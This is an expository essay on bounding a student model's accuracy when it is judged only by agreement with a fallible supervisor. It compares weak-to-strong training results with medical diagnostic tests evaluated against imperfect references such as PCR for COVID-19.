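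Later tests suggest that agreement is a useful guide to accuracy but not a guarantee of it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examined image classifiers on data unlike their training data. Calibration was much worse on the RxRx1 collection than on ImageNet-R, but agreement ranked performance better on RxRx1, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.93. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three different language models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was again 0.98. In *NepPlural* (2026), however, language models had to assign a persona, such as "Pro-Migration", to every Nepali comment about migration. They agreed with each other but often assigned a persona where human annotators saw none, and only the human labels revealed the error.

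Even where disagreement equals error for two runs of one training procedure, the equality doesn't transfer to a student and its supervisor. The two runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the probabilities. They therefore have the same expected error rate, and when they disagree on a yes/no question each is equally likely to be right, so q is one half on average. With a student and its supervisor, q is unknown, and the student isn't an independent run because it learned from the supervisor's answers. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) reports that disagreement matches the average error of the two networks. If we applied that to the three worlds, where D is 0.2 and the supervisor's error rate is 0.3, we would conclude that the student's error rate is 0.1, which is correct in world A but badly wrong in world B.

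A better idea is to train two students on the same supervisor's labels from different random starts, which makes them exchangeable. But the networks of Jiang and colleagues were calibrated to the kind of labels they had trained on, which for the students are the supervisor's labels. If the finding carries over, the two students will disagree with each other on new cases about as often as each disagrees with the supervisor, and we could already measure disagreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor marks every sarcastic review as positive and both students learn this, they will agree on all of those reviews.

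### The history of training

Suppose that early in training a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of the training cases, and by the end on only 5%. One explanation is that the student first learned the task and then memorised the supervisor's mistakes. Another is that the supervisor was right about some difficult cases, which the student took longer to learn. On yes/no questions, the recorded answers fit both explanations, because reversing the true labels of the cases where the student changed its answer turns one explanation into the other without changing any recorded answer.

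The first explanation describes some systems. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies inputs that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. The supervisor can use only the easy clue and guesses when it is missing. The student learns the hard clue from cases that contain both, which the supervisor labels correctly, and can then apply it to the cases where the supervisor guessed. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training when it matches every correct training label and contradicts every wrong one. In a simulation with 20,000 training cases and a supervisor that was right 85% of the time, the student came close to perfect accuracy on new cases. With further training, its accuracy fell as its agreement with the supervisor's labels rose.

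Yet late imitation doesn't always mean that the student has lost its advantage. With 2,000 training cases instead of 20,000, the student in the same simulation was still more accurate than its supervisor on new cases after learning to fit the training labels. With 75 cases, it reproduced every training label and was about as accurate as the supervisor. Some students also never gain an early advantage. In the simulations of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a poorly pre-trained student never overtook its supervisor, while a well pre-trained one quickly did and later overfitted to the supervisor's systematic errors.

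If we assume that correct labels are easier to learn than wrong ones, changes in a student's answers during training can help us decide when to stop. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) counts how many of a model's answers on the training set change from one pass through the data to the next. The count typically reaches its minimum just before the model begins to fit wrong labels heavily, so the method stops training there, without using true labels. This can pick out a good version of the student, but it doesn't show that this version beats the supervisor. The assumption is also doubtful for mistakes that follow a simple pattern, because a student may learn them early.

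The best time to stop training can depend on the unknown truth. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse a very wide student network that learns numerical predictions from a narrower one. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly its supervisor's error. If training stops at the right time, the student's error can fall to the order of the supervisor's error squared, which is around 0.0001 for a supervisor's error of 0.01. But the right time depends on how complex the true target is, and a target with simple and complex parts may need a different stopping time for each. In OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap than choosing it with the supervisor's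 labels.

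## Bounds on student accuracy when the supervisor's accuracy is known

We can sometimes learn a supervisor's error rate, e_W, without knowing the correct answers to the student's cases. For example, a company might test its annotators on old cases whose outcomes are now known, and assume that they are equally reliable on new ones. We then know e_W as well as the disagreement rate, D. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied this situation for a classifier and a human labeller with a known mislabelling rate. They first assumed that the two were statistically independent, and calculated how many imperfect labels are worth one perfect label. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the classifier's error rate that hold without independence. For yes/no questions, we can find the tightest such bounds by counting cases.

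### The sharp interval

Let x be the share of all cases on which the student corrects the supervisor, which is qD in the notation used earlier. The equation for relative accuracy, e_W − e_S = (2q − 1)D, then becomes

e_S = e_W + D − 2x

Only x is unknown on the right-hand side. It can't exceed D, because every correction is a disagreement, and it can't exceed e_W, because the supervisor has only that many errors to correct. It also can't be negative. There is one more limit if the supervisor errs very often. The agreed cases have room for at most 1 − D of its errors, so any errors beyond that must be among the disagreements, where the student is then right. Together,

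max(0, e_W + D − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(e_W, D)

and substituting the two ends into the formula for e_S gives

|e_W − D| ≤ e_S ≤ min(e_W + D, 2 − e_W − D)

To prove that these bounds are sharp, we need a world at each end that fits the same recorded answers and the same e_W. We can build one by choosing the true labels:

- For the lower end with D ≤ e_W, make the student right on every disagreement and put the supervisor's other errors, e_W − D, among the agreed cases. The student shares those and makes no others.
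- For the lower end with D > e_W, make all agreed answers right and put all the supervisor's errors among the disagreements. The student is wrong on the remaining disagreements, D − e_W.
- For the upper end with e_W + D ≤ 1, make the student wrong on every disagreement and put all the supervisor's errors among the agreed cases. The student is wrong on e_W + D.
- For the upper end with e_W + D > 1, make all agreed answers wrong and put the supervisor's other errors, e_W + D − 1, among the disagreements. The student is right only on those, so its error rate is 2 − e_W − D.

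Intermediate values of x give every error rate between the two endpoints, so the identified set is the whole interval. Also recording the inputs or confidence scores doesn't narrow the interval, because we can choose at random which disagreements and which agreed cases the supervisor gets wrong.

| Supervisor's error rate, e_W | Disagreement rate, D | Lowest possible e_S | Highest possible e_S | Relative accuracy |
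|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 to +0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.15 to +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.30 to −0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.40 to +0.20 |

Worlds A and B from earlier are the two ends of the interval in the first row. In general, the width of the interval is twice the smallest of e_W, 1 − e_W, D and 1 − D. The interval is narrow if the student rarely disagrees with its supervisor, but then the student's accuracy must be close to the supervisor's.

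The interval is also narrow if the supervisor is nearly perfect. Scoring a model against human labels as if they were always correct amounts to using D as an estimate of e_S. The bounds imply that this estimate is off by at most e_W, which is one percentage point if 1% of the labels are wrong. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not for deciding whether the model's error rate is above or below 1%.

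With three or more possible answers, only the last upper limit changes. The student and supervisor can then disagree and both be wrong, so the student can be wrong on every case when e_W + D is above 1. The upper limit on the student's error rate becomes the smaller of e_W + D and 1. Bounds on sensitivity (accuracy on truly-yes cases) and specificity (accuracy on truly-no cases) need a different calculation.

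### Ruling superiority out

Suppose the supervisor is better than chance, so e_W is below one half. If D is at least 2e_W, the lower end of the interval is at least e_W, so the student can at best match the supervisor. Even if the student corrects all of the supervisor's errors, those corrections account for at most half of the disagreements, and the student is wrong on the rest. In the fourth row of the table, the student is certainly worse than the supervisor.

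When the supervisor is known to be better than chance, some values of D imply that the student is less accurate than its supervisor, but none imply that it is more accurate. The upper bound on the student's error rate is either e_W + D, which is never below e_W, or 2 − e_W − D, which is at least 1 − e_W and so above e_W. If the supervisor is known to be worse than chance, D can imply that the student has improved on it. For example, if the supervisor is wrong on 80% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 60%, the student's error rate is at most 60%.

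*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a similar asymmetry when we know neither error rate. Two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas two who always agree could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%. The paper approaches this by listing, for a test of a given size, all the counts of right and wrong answers that fit the experts' responses. This list is the identified set for that test.

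In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses such lists to check language models that grade other models. For each of 25 pairs of chatbot replies, two graders chose the first reply, the second or a tie. The graders' proportions of the three verdicts differed so much that they couldn't both be at least 50% accurate on every verdict, whatever the right verdicts were. The check doesn't identify which grader fell short.

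If the student and supervisor disagree on 30% of yes/no cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 15% or more, but we can't tell which from the disagreement rate alone. If we also know that the supervisor is wrong on 10%, the student must be wrong on at least 20%. If they agree on every case, the student's error rate equals the supervisor's, so knowing one gives us the other.

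### Where the supervisor's error rate might come from

If several raters have labelled the same cases, we may be able to estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, assumes that raters are equally accurate and judge each case independently. If there are two possible answers and each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 58% of cases and do better than chance, p must be 0.7.

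This method doesn't assume that the student and supervisor err independently, but it does assume that the raters do, so it can badly underestimate their error rate if they share mistakes. Two raters who are each wrong on 30% of cases, and wrong together on 20%, agree on 80% of them. From that agreement, the formula would give an error rate of about 11%. If a student disagreed with one of these raters on 25% of cases, we would conclude that the student couldn't be more accurate than the rater, since 25% is more than twice 11%. But the rater's true error rate is 30%, so the student's could be as low as 5%.

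We can assume an upper limit on the supervisor's error rate instead of an exact figure. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, do something like this for software that sorts malicious programs into families. They group files that almost certainly belong to the same family, without knowing which family it is, and ask domain experts to choose a number of errors that the grouping very probably doesn't exceed. They then widen their bounds by that number divided by the number of files. For accuracy, the method gives only an upper bound, so it too can show that a classifier is poor but not that it is good.

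If the supervisor's error rate is at most u, and the student and supervisor disagree on a fraction D of cases, then the student's error rate is at least D − u. The student therefore can't be more accurate than the supervisor if D is 2u or more. For example, if u = 0.1 and D = 0.25, the student's error rate is at least 0.15, while the supervisor's is at most 0.1. This conclusion depends on u being a correct upper bound.

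### An assumption strong enough to establish superiority

To conclude that the student has outperformed its supervisor, we have to assume something about how their errors coincide. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that where the human labels are wrong, the student is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For yes/no questions, this means the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors. They prove that, under this assumption, the student's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the labels, or e_S ≤ D in our notation.

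In the example with e_W = 0.3 and D = 0.2, this shrinks the interval from 0.1–0.5 to 0.1–0.2, so the student is clearly better. The same happens whenever D is below e_W.

Xu and colleagues' assumption is stronger than the conclusion requires. The student is more accurate than the supervisor if it is right on more than half of the disagreements, so x only has to exceed D/2. This is equivalent to the student repeating less than a share 1 − D/(2e_W) of the supervisor's errors, which is two thirds in the example. Xu and colleagues assume that it repeats less than half, which in the example already implies that the student is more accurate.

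Xu and colleagues bound human accuracy instead of taking it as given. They assume that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right, and prove that average human accuracy is then at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators (counting each annotator's agreement with themselves, which hardly matters if there are many). If average agreement in a large pool is 64%, average accuracy is at most about 80%. A model that agrees with the combined labels on 85% of cases would then beat the average annotator, provided that both assumptions hold. Using this method, they concluded that several models for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another were probably already superhuman.

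The assumptions were tested on artificial tasks where rules supplied the correct answers. It is hard to say whether the results carry over to natural language, because a model trained on human labels could have learned the mistakes that people make consistently, and those are the cases it needs to get right.

### What a known error covariance adds

If k is the error covariance, the joint error rate is k + e_S·e_W. Putting this into D = e_S + e_W − 2e_SW gives

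D = e_S + e_W − 2k − 2e_S·e_W

and solving for the student's error rate,

e_S = (D − e_W + 2k) / (1 − 2e_W)

In the example, the student's error rate is (2k − 0.1)/0.4, where k is the covariance. A covariance of 0.07 gives an error rate of 0.1, as in world A, and a covariance of 0.15 gives 0.5, as in world B. The formula does not work when the supervisor is right exactly half the time, because the student's error rate cancels out of the equation. This leaves D = 0.5 − 2k, so the disagreement rate gives only the covariance.

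For e_W below one half, we can ask when the formula gives an error rate below e_W. Multiplying out and rearranging, the student is better exactly when

k < e_W(1 − e_W) − D/2

The first term on the right is the covariance for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, which is 0.21 in the example. Subtracting half the disagreement rate gives a threshold of 0.11. The student is more accurate than its supervisor if the covariance is below 0.11, equally accurate if it is 0.11, and less accurate if it is above 0.11.

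This lets us do a sensitivity analysis, which means varying an assumption to see when the conclusion changes. We first find the possible covariances by putting the two ends of the interval into the formula. In the example they run from 0.07 to 0.15, with the threshold at the midpoint, 0.11. We then need evidence about where in that range k is likely to be, such as measurements on similar tasks for which true labels exist. If those tasks gave covariances between 0.08 and 0.10, the student's error rate would be between 0.15 and 0.25, and the student would be more accurate than the supervisor. If they gave 0.08 to 0.12, we could not tell which was more accurate.

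The supervisor's error rate is usually uncertain as well, so we should vary both. The next table shows the student's error rate for D = 0.2.

| | k = 0.08 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_W = 0.25 | 0.22 (student better) | 0.30 (student worse) | 0.38 (student worse) |
| e_W = 0.30 | 0.15 (student better) | 0.25 (student better) | 0.35 (student worse) |
| e_W = 0.35 | impossible | 0.17 (student better) | 0.30 (student better) |

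In the middle column, where the covariance is fixed at 0.10, the student goes from 5 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor to 18 points more accurate as the supervisor's error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35. One combination with e_W = 0.35 is impossible because the formula gives a student error rate of 0.03, below the minimum of 0.15 for that value of e_W. The agreement data can therefore rule out some pairs of assumptions, but can't identify the correct one.

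Small mistakes in estimating k also have large effects when the supervisor is weak. A change of 0.01 in the covariance moves the student's error rate by 0.02/(1 − 2e_W), which is 5 percentage points for a supervisor that is wrong on 30% of cases and 20 points for one that is wrong on 45%. Experts may find it easier to estimate the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats than to estimate a covariance. The threshold of 0.11 corresponds to the two thirds found above, and somebody who knows the task could at least try to judge whether the student repeats more than that share.

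### Why a known correlation can leave two answers

Researchers often report the correlation between two models' errors instead of the covariance. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) lists it among ten measures of how differently a group of classifiers errs. Solving for the student's error rate using a correlation from a similar task may give two solutions.

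The correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the two error indicators, and the student's standard deviation depends on the error rate that we are trying to find. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 + 0.2e_S, so a correlation of ρ means that

(0.05 + 0.2e_S)² = 0.21ρ²·e_S(1 − e_S)

This equation is quadratic, and for ρ ≈ 0.509 its solutions are e_S = 0.1 and e_S ≈ 0.265. The covariance is 0.07 in the first case and about 0.103 in the second, but the student's errors also vary more in the second, so the correlation is the same. Both error rates are within the interval from 0.1 to 0.5, so the data don't exclude either.

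Here the student is more accurate than its supervisor under both solutions, though only slightly under the second. With e_W = 0.4 and D = 0.2, even knowing the correlation may not determine which of the two is more accurate, because a correlation of about 0.612 fits both a student that is wrong on 20% of cases and one that is wrong on 50%.

Yule's Q, another of Kuncheva and Whitaker's measures, would be even worse. It takes the product of the share of cases both get right and the share both get wrong, subtracts the product of the two shares where only one is wrong, and divides the result by the sum of the two products. In world A the student is never wrong alone, and in world B the supervisor is never wrong alone, so the second product is zero and Q is 1 in both worlds. Yet the student is 20 points more accurate than the supervisor in world A and 20 points less accurate in world B.

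The joint error rate e_SW avoids these problems, because the equation for D rearranges to e_S = D − e_W + 2e_SW, which has one solution for every e_W, including one half. This is a reason to prefer it when choosing which statistic to carry over from a labelled task. The resulting estimate of e_S will still be too low if the student and supervisor share more errors on the new task than on the labelled one.

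### Co-validation and disagreement as a lower bound on error

We can now see the co-validation bound of Madani and colleagues, which concerns two independently trained models, as a result about covariance. Again, e(x) is the probability that a newly trained model is wrong on case x, and e is its average over cases. Two independently trained models are both wrong on x with probability e(x)², so their joint error rate is the average of e(x)². This exceeds e² by the variance of e(x), so that variance is their error covariance. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all cases are equally hard.

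Putting equal error rates e and a covariance of at least zero into the formula for D gives d ≤ 2e − 2e², where d is the rate at which the two models disagree. Solving for e gives the same lower bound as before, which is 20% when the models disagree on 32% of cases. Without the covariance assumption, we could say only that two equally accurate models are each wrong on at least half of 32%, or 16%.

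It is a mild assumption that a student's errors have non-negative covariance with those of the supervisor whose labels it learned from, though this isn't guaranteed, because the two aren't independent runs of one algorithm. When D is above e_W, the assumption raises the lower limit on the student's error rate to (D − e_W)/(1 − 2e_W). The student's error rate equals this limit if the errors are independent. For a supervisor that is wrong on 10% of cases and a disagreement rate of 0.3, the limit rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Under the assumption, the student can't be more accurate than the supervisor once D reaches 2e_W(1 − e_W), here 0.18, instead of 2e_W, here 0.20. In the main example, D is below e_W, so the assumption doesn't change the bounds.

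Madani and colleagues also tested how close the bound is to the true error. They split a training set in half, trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) on each half, and measured how often the two disagreed on unlabelled cases. One task was to tell messages about baseball from those about hockey. Their estimate was the larger of the disagreement bound and the error on the training data, to guard against algorithms that are consistent but inaccurate. When the training cases were chosen at random, this estimate was below the true error on every dataset for the models trained on half the data.

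The estimate was more useful in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which cases people label and tends to pick hard ones. Cross-validation, which tests a model on labelled cases held back from training, overestimated the error because of these hard cases. Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled cases gave a closer estimate. It also helped in choosing among twenty versions of a model, where the combined estimate did better than two-fold cross-validation in 16 of 26 experiments and worse in 5. But Madani and colleagues note that a model could memorise its training data and give one constant answer everywhere else. Both parts of the estimate would then be low, however often the model was wrong on new cases.

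## New medical tests judged against an imperfect reference

Medical researchers had this problem long before language models were trained on other models' labels. They can't be certain which patients are ill, so they usually compare a new test with an established one, the reference, which also makes mistakes. The new test corresponds to the student and the reference to the supervisor. Their errors can be correlated even though the new test isn't trained on the reference's results, for instance because both analyse the same swab.

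Missing an illness and raising a false alarm have very different consequences, so medicine measures them separately. This changes the bounds.

### Sensitivity, specificity and their apparent versions

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it marks as positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it marks as negative. In the earlier notation, these are 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₀ for the new test, and 1 − w₁ and 1 − w₀ for the reference. Calculating them requires knowing who is actually ill. A study that has only the reference can instead report the new test's apparent sensitivity, which is the share of the reference's positives that the new test also marks as positive, and its apparent specificity, which is the share of the reference's negatives that it also marks as negative.

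The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these tests, works through an example with 220 people in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The numbers in brackets can be calculated only if each person's true condition is known.

| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 (39 ill) | 5 (5 ill) |
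| New test negative | 4 (1 ill) | 171 (6 ill) |

The new test's apparent sensitivity is 40/44, or 90.9%, but it detects 44 of the 51 people who are ill, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. Its apparent specificity is 171/176, or 97.2%, and its true specificity is 99.4%. Comparing the new test with the reference therefore overstates its sensitivity and understates its specificity.

The new test has higher true sensitivity and specificity than the reference, which finds only 40 of the 51 ill people and raises four false alarms to the new test's one. A study that treats the reference as perfect can't show this, because it gives the reference 100% on both measures by definition and counts every disagreement as an error by the new test. The new test can at best tie. A perfect test would look even worse than the new one. Its apparent sensitivity would also be 90.9%, but its apparent specificity would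 be only 93.8%, because it would correctly contradict the reference on 11 of its 176 negatives.

The FDA writes in its guidance that poor agreement might mean the new test is better or worse than the comparator, and that there is "no statistical solution" for determining which. If the comparator isn't an accepted reference standard, the agency asks manufacturers to use the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers similar terms.

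A reference standard in the FDA's sense is only the best available method. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, objects that studies may therefore report "sensitivity" when they have measured agreement with a fallible reference. Obradović also reads the FDA's guidance as accepting that a conventional study can never show that a new test is better than its reference, even if it is.

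### Correlated errors can raise or lower apparent accuracy

Correlated errors increase a new test's agreement with the reference, but they don't always make the test look more accurate than it is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show this in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*. In their example, the new test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. Apparent sensitivity is then too low when the illness is rare and too high when it is common. The reverse is true of apparent specificity.

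We can see why from a formula that Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive. With π as the share of people who are ill, and c₁ and c₀ as the error covariances among the ill and the healthy,

apparent sensitivity − true sensitivity = [πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀ − (1 − π)w₀(1 − s₁ − s₀)] / (share of people the reference marks positive)

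Positive covariances push apparent sensitivity up. If the new test is informative, the last term pushes it down, because the new test's correct negatives are counted as misses wherever the reference gives a false positive. If the errors are conditionally independent, only the last term remains, so apparent sensitivity can't exceed true sensitivity. The same is true of specificity.

The next table applies the formula to Walter and colleagues' case. It uses an invented covariance of 0.08 in each class (an error correlation of 0.5), since their example specifies only a moderate positive dependence.

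| Share of people who are ill | Apparent sensitivity, independent errors | Apparent sensitivity, correlated errors | Apparent specificity, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The new test's true sensitivity is 0.80 throughout. When only 10% of people are ill, more than two thirds of the reference's positives are false alarms, and the new test looks insensitive because it is correctly negative for many of them. When 90% are ill, false alarms are rare. The reference also misses many of the ill people whom the new test misses, so apparent sensitivity leaves them out, which makes it too high. With this covariance, the two effects cancel when a third of people are ill.

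Overall agreement is 84% in all three rows, which overstates the true accuracy of 80%. With half the covariance, agreement would be 76%, which understates the accuracy. So even if we know the errors are positively correlated, we can't tell whether agreement is too high or too low without knowing how strong the correlation is.

### Sharp bounds on sensitivity and specificity

Obradović assumes nothing about how the errors are related, but does assume that we know the reference's sensitivity and specificity. The bounds then follow in five steps:

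1. Find the share of people who are ill. If the reference marks a share R of people as positive, then R = π(1 − w₁) + (1 − π)w₀, so π = (R − w₀) / (1 − w₁ − w₀). This requires a reference that marks ill people as positive more often than healthy ones.
2. Split the reference's positives and negatives into ill and healthy people, using π and the reference's error rates.
3. Take the reference's negatives. We know how many of them are ill and how many the new test marks as positive, but not how far those two groups overlap. The overlap is at most the smaller group. It is at least the amount by which the two groups together exceed the number of reference negatives, or zero if they don't. The same reasoning applies to the reference's positives.
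4. Add the two overlaps and divide by the number of ill people to get the new test's sensitivity. The overlap among the reference's negatives doesn't restrict the one among its positives, so both can be at their extremes together, and the bounds are sharp.
5. Work out the specificity. The new test's total number of positives is fixed, so every additional ill person it finds means one fewer false alarm.

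If the new test marks a share T of people as positive, the last step gives

specificity = 1 − (T − π × sensitivity) / (1 − π)

This is the equation of a straight line, so the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity form a line segment.

In Obradović's example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Out of 1,000 people, 450 test positive on both the new test and the reference, 450 test negative on both, 50 test positive only on the new test, and 50 test positive only on the reference. The reference has 500 positives in total, so the prevalence is π = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5. Of the people it marks as positive, 450 are ill and 50 are healthy, and of those it marks as negative, 50 are ill and 450 are healthy.

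The new test marks 450 of the reference's 500 positives as positive, and 450 of those 500 people are ill, so it finds between 400 and 450 ill people among them. It finds between 0 and 50 among the reference's negatives, so its sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1. The test has 500 positives in total, so it gives 100 false alarms if it finds 400 ill people and none if it finds all 500. The possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity therefore lie on a segment from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1). A sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8 are each possible, but not together, because the test would need 600 positives.

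The new test could be perfect, or it could be wrong twice as often as the reference. These bounds can include values better than the reference's, which a conventional study excludes from the start. Obradović presents this as an advantage, but the bounds show only that the new test could be better than the reference.

If the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known, they can sometimes establish that the new test has higher overall accuracy. The overall error rate alone can't establish this for a supervisor that is better than chance. But a more accurate test can still be useless. If 10 in 1,000 people are ill and the reference detects all ten but also raises 99 false alarms, a test that marks everybody as negative is more accurate than the reference because it is wrong about only ten people. If the reference is right about most healthy people, the bounds can't show that a new test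 is better on both sensitivity and specificity. Whenever they guarantee that its sensitivity is higher than the reference's, they also allow its specificity to be as low as w₀, the reference's false-alarm rate.

### The tendency to wrongly agree

Two tests that use the same swab will often fail together, because neither can detect the virus if the swab didn't pick it up. Obradović turns this into an assumption, called the tendency to wrongly agree, that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to be right. The assumption can apply to ill people, healthy people or both.

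In the example, the reference misses 50 ill people. If the tests tend to wrongly agree about the ill, the new test finds at most 25 of these, and the top of the segment falls from (1, 1) to (0.95, 0.95). If they also tend to wrongly agree about the healthy, the new test repeats at least 25 of the reference's 50 false alarms. At most 425 of the 450 people both tests call positive are then ill, so the new test finds at most 450 ill people, including the other 25. The top falls to (0.9, 0.9), which means the new test can at best match the reference.

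For overall accuracy, this is the reverse of Xu and colleagues' assumption that the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. A new test that corrects at most half of the reference's errors has an error rate of at least D, the rate at which the two disagree. In the example, D and the reference's error rate are both 0.1, so such a test cannot be more accurate than the reference. If the reference were wrong on 30% of cases and the two disagreed on 20%, such a test could still be more accurate.

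The assumption that two tests err independently is more plausible for some tests than for others. Obradović cites earlier work on throat swabs for streptococcal infection, where a patient who has a viral sore throat but carries the bacteria may get false positives on two different tests. Two skin tests for tuberculosis may share both false positives and false negatives because they depend on the same antibody reaction.

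### A rapid test for COVID-19

Obradović applies the bounds to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that detects viral proteins. The FDA required manufacturers of such tests to use PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, as the reference. The manufacturer's study gave an apparent miss rate (one minus the apparent sensitivity) of 8.3% in its interim results and 15.4% in its final results. The test's instructions quoted both results.

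The final study tested 460 people within seven days of their first symptoms. PCR and BinaxNOW were both positive for 99 people and both negative for 338. PCR alone was positive for 18, and BinaxNOW alone for 5. Obradović assumes that PCR never gives a false positive, that it detects 90% of infections, and that the two tests tend to miss the same infected people.

PCR was positive for 117 people. If these are 90% of the infected, 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13 of them. BinaxNOW certainly found 99 infections. Anywhere from none to all of its 5 additional positives might be infections that PCR missed, so it found between 99 and 104 of the 130, and its true miss rate was between 20% and 23.8%. Both published figures are too low, mainly because they leave out infections that both tests missed.

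Assuming that the tests tend to wrongly agree does not change these figures. Under that assumption, BinaxNOW would find at most half of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but only 5 people could be such cases. In a separate sample of 877 people without symptoms, the assumption narrows the range for the miss rate from 28.8%–38.1% to 33.1%–38.1%. For people with symptoms in the same independent study, the range is 25.6%–26.3%.

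The FDA granted emergency authorisation to tests with an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. BinaxNOW's apparent sensitivity of 84.6% exceeds this threshold, but its true sensitivity is estimated to be between 76.1% and 80%. These bounds also have sampling error and depend on the share of infections that PCR is assumed to detect. If that share is anywhere between 80% and 90%, BinaxNOW's estimated miss rate could be as high as 32.3%.

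BinaxNOW is also certainly less accurate overall than PCR under these assumptions. PCR's overall error rate would be 13 in 460, or 2.8%. The interval for BinaxNOW's error rate, e_S, uses only PCR's error rate and D, so it extends down to 2.2%. But all of PCR's errors are missed infections. BinaxNOW can have corrected at most 5 of them, and it missed 18 infections that PCR found, so its error rate is at least 5.7%.

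### How anyone could know the reference's accuracy

Measuring the reference's accuracy in the usual way would require a second reference of known accuracy, which would require a third. Obradović concedes that this looks circular, but points out that conventional studies already assume a value for the reference's accuracy, namely 100%.

PCR doesn't react to other viruses in samples prepared in a laboratory, which is the reason for assuming that it never gives a false positive. Laboratory samples are less informative about missed infections, because an infected patient may have no virus at the place swabbed.

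Obradović relies on two sources for PCR's sensitivity. Kanji and colleagues looked for people who first tested negative and then positive within the incubation period, and retested their original samples with three other PCR tests. They counted the first result as a miss if at least two of the three were positive, and estimated a sensitivity of 90.3%. But retesting a sample can't reveal an infection if the swab collected no virus, so this method probably overestimates sensitivity. Arevalo-Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted the first result as a miss whenever a patient with symptoms tested negative and later positive. Obradović uses 90% because it was the only one of their three US estimates without a high risk of bias, but most estimates from their 34 datasets were lower.

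Doctors later learn some patients' true diagnoses from autopsies, biopsies or their response to a treatment that works for only one illness. Hui and Walter's method can estimate a test's accuracy without a reference of known accuracy, but only under other assumptions. The FDA acknowledges that previous studies in similar patients may occasionally have established a comparator's accuracy well enough.

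If we know only ranges for the reference's sensitivity and specificity, we can calculate a segment for each possible pair and combine them. The identified set is then usually an area instead of a line segment. For a supervisor of AI systems, the equivalent of a biopsy would be a question whose answer somebody later finds out. The supervisor might be more accurate on such questions than on those nobody can ever check.

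### Rechecking only the conflicts

A cheaper approach is to find the truth only for the people on whom the new test and the reference disagree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe this as the traditional solution, known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Researchers give these people a third test, the resolver. Where it contradicts the reference, they change the reference result, and then they calculate sensitivity and specificity from the revised table.

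In the example of 220 people, the tests disagree on nine. A perfect resolver would agree with the new test on eight of them, raising overall agreement in the revised table from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's sensitivity would appear to be 45/46, or 97.8%, although its true sensitivity is 86.3%. The method never rechecks the six ill people whom both tests missed, so it counts them as healthy.

Hadgu called discrepant analysis "a biased and an unscientific method" in the title of a 1999 critique, which Obradović cites. One objection is that the new test's results affect which patients are rechecked, and therefore the reference results against which the test is judged. Another is that revising the table can never lower agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA notes that even resolving disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement.

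The test used to settle disagreements may also share errors with one of the tests being compared. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* examined four studies of a new PCR-based test for stomach infections, all of which used other PCR methods to settle disagreements between the new test and older methods. These other PCR methods generally agreed with the new test when it alone was positive, as expected, but more often agreed with the older methods when it alone was negative.

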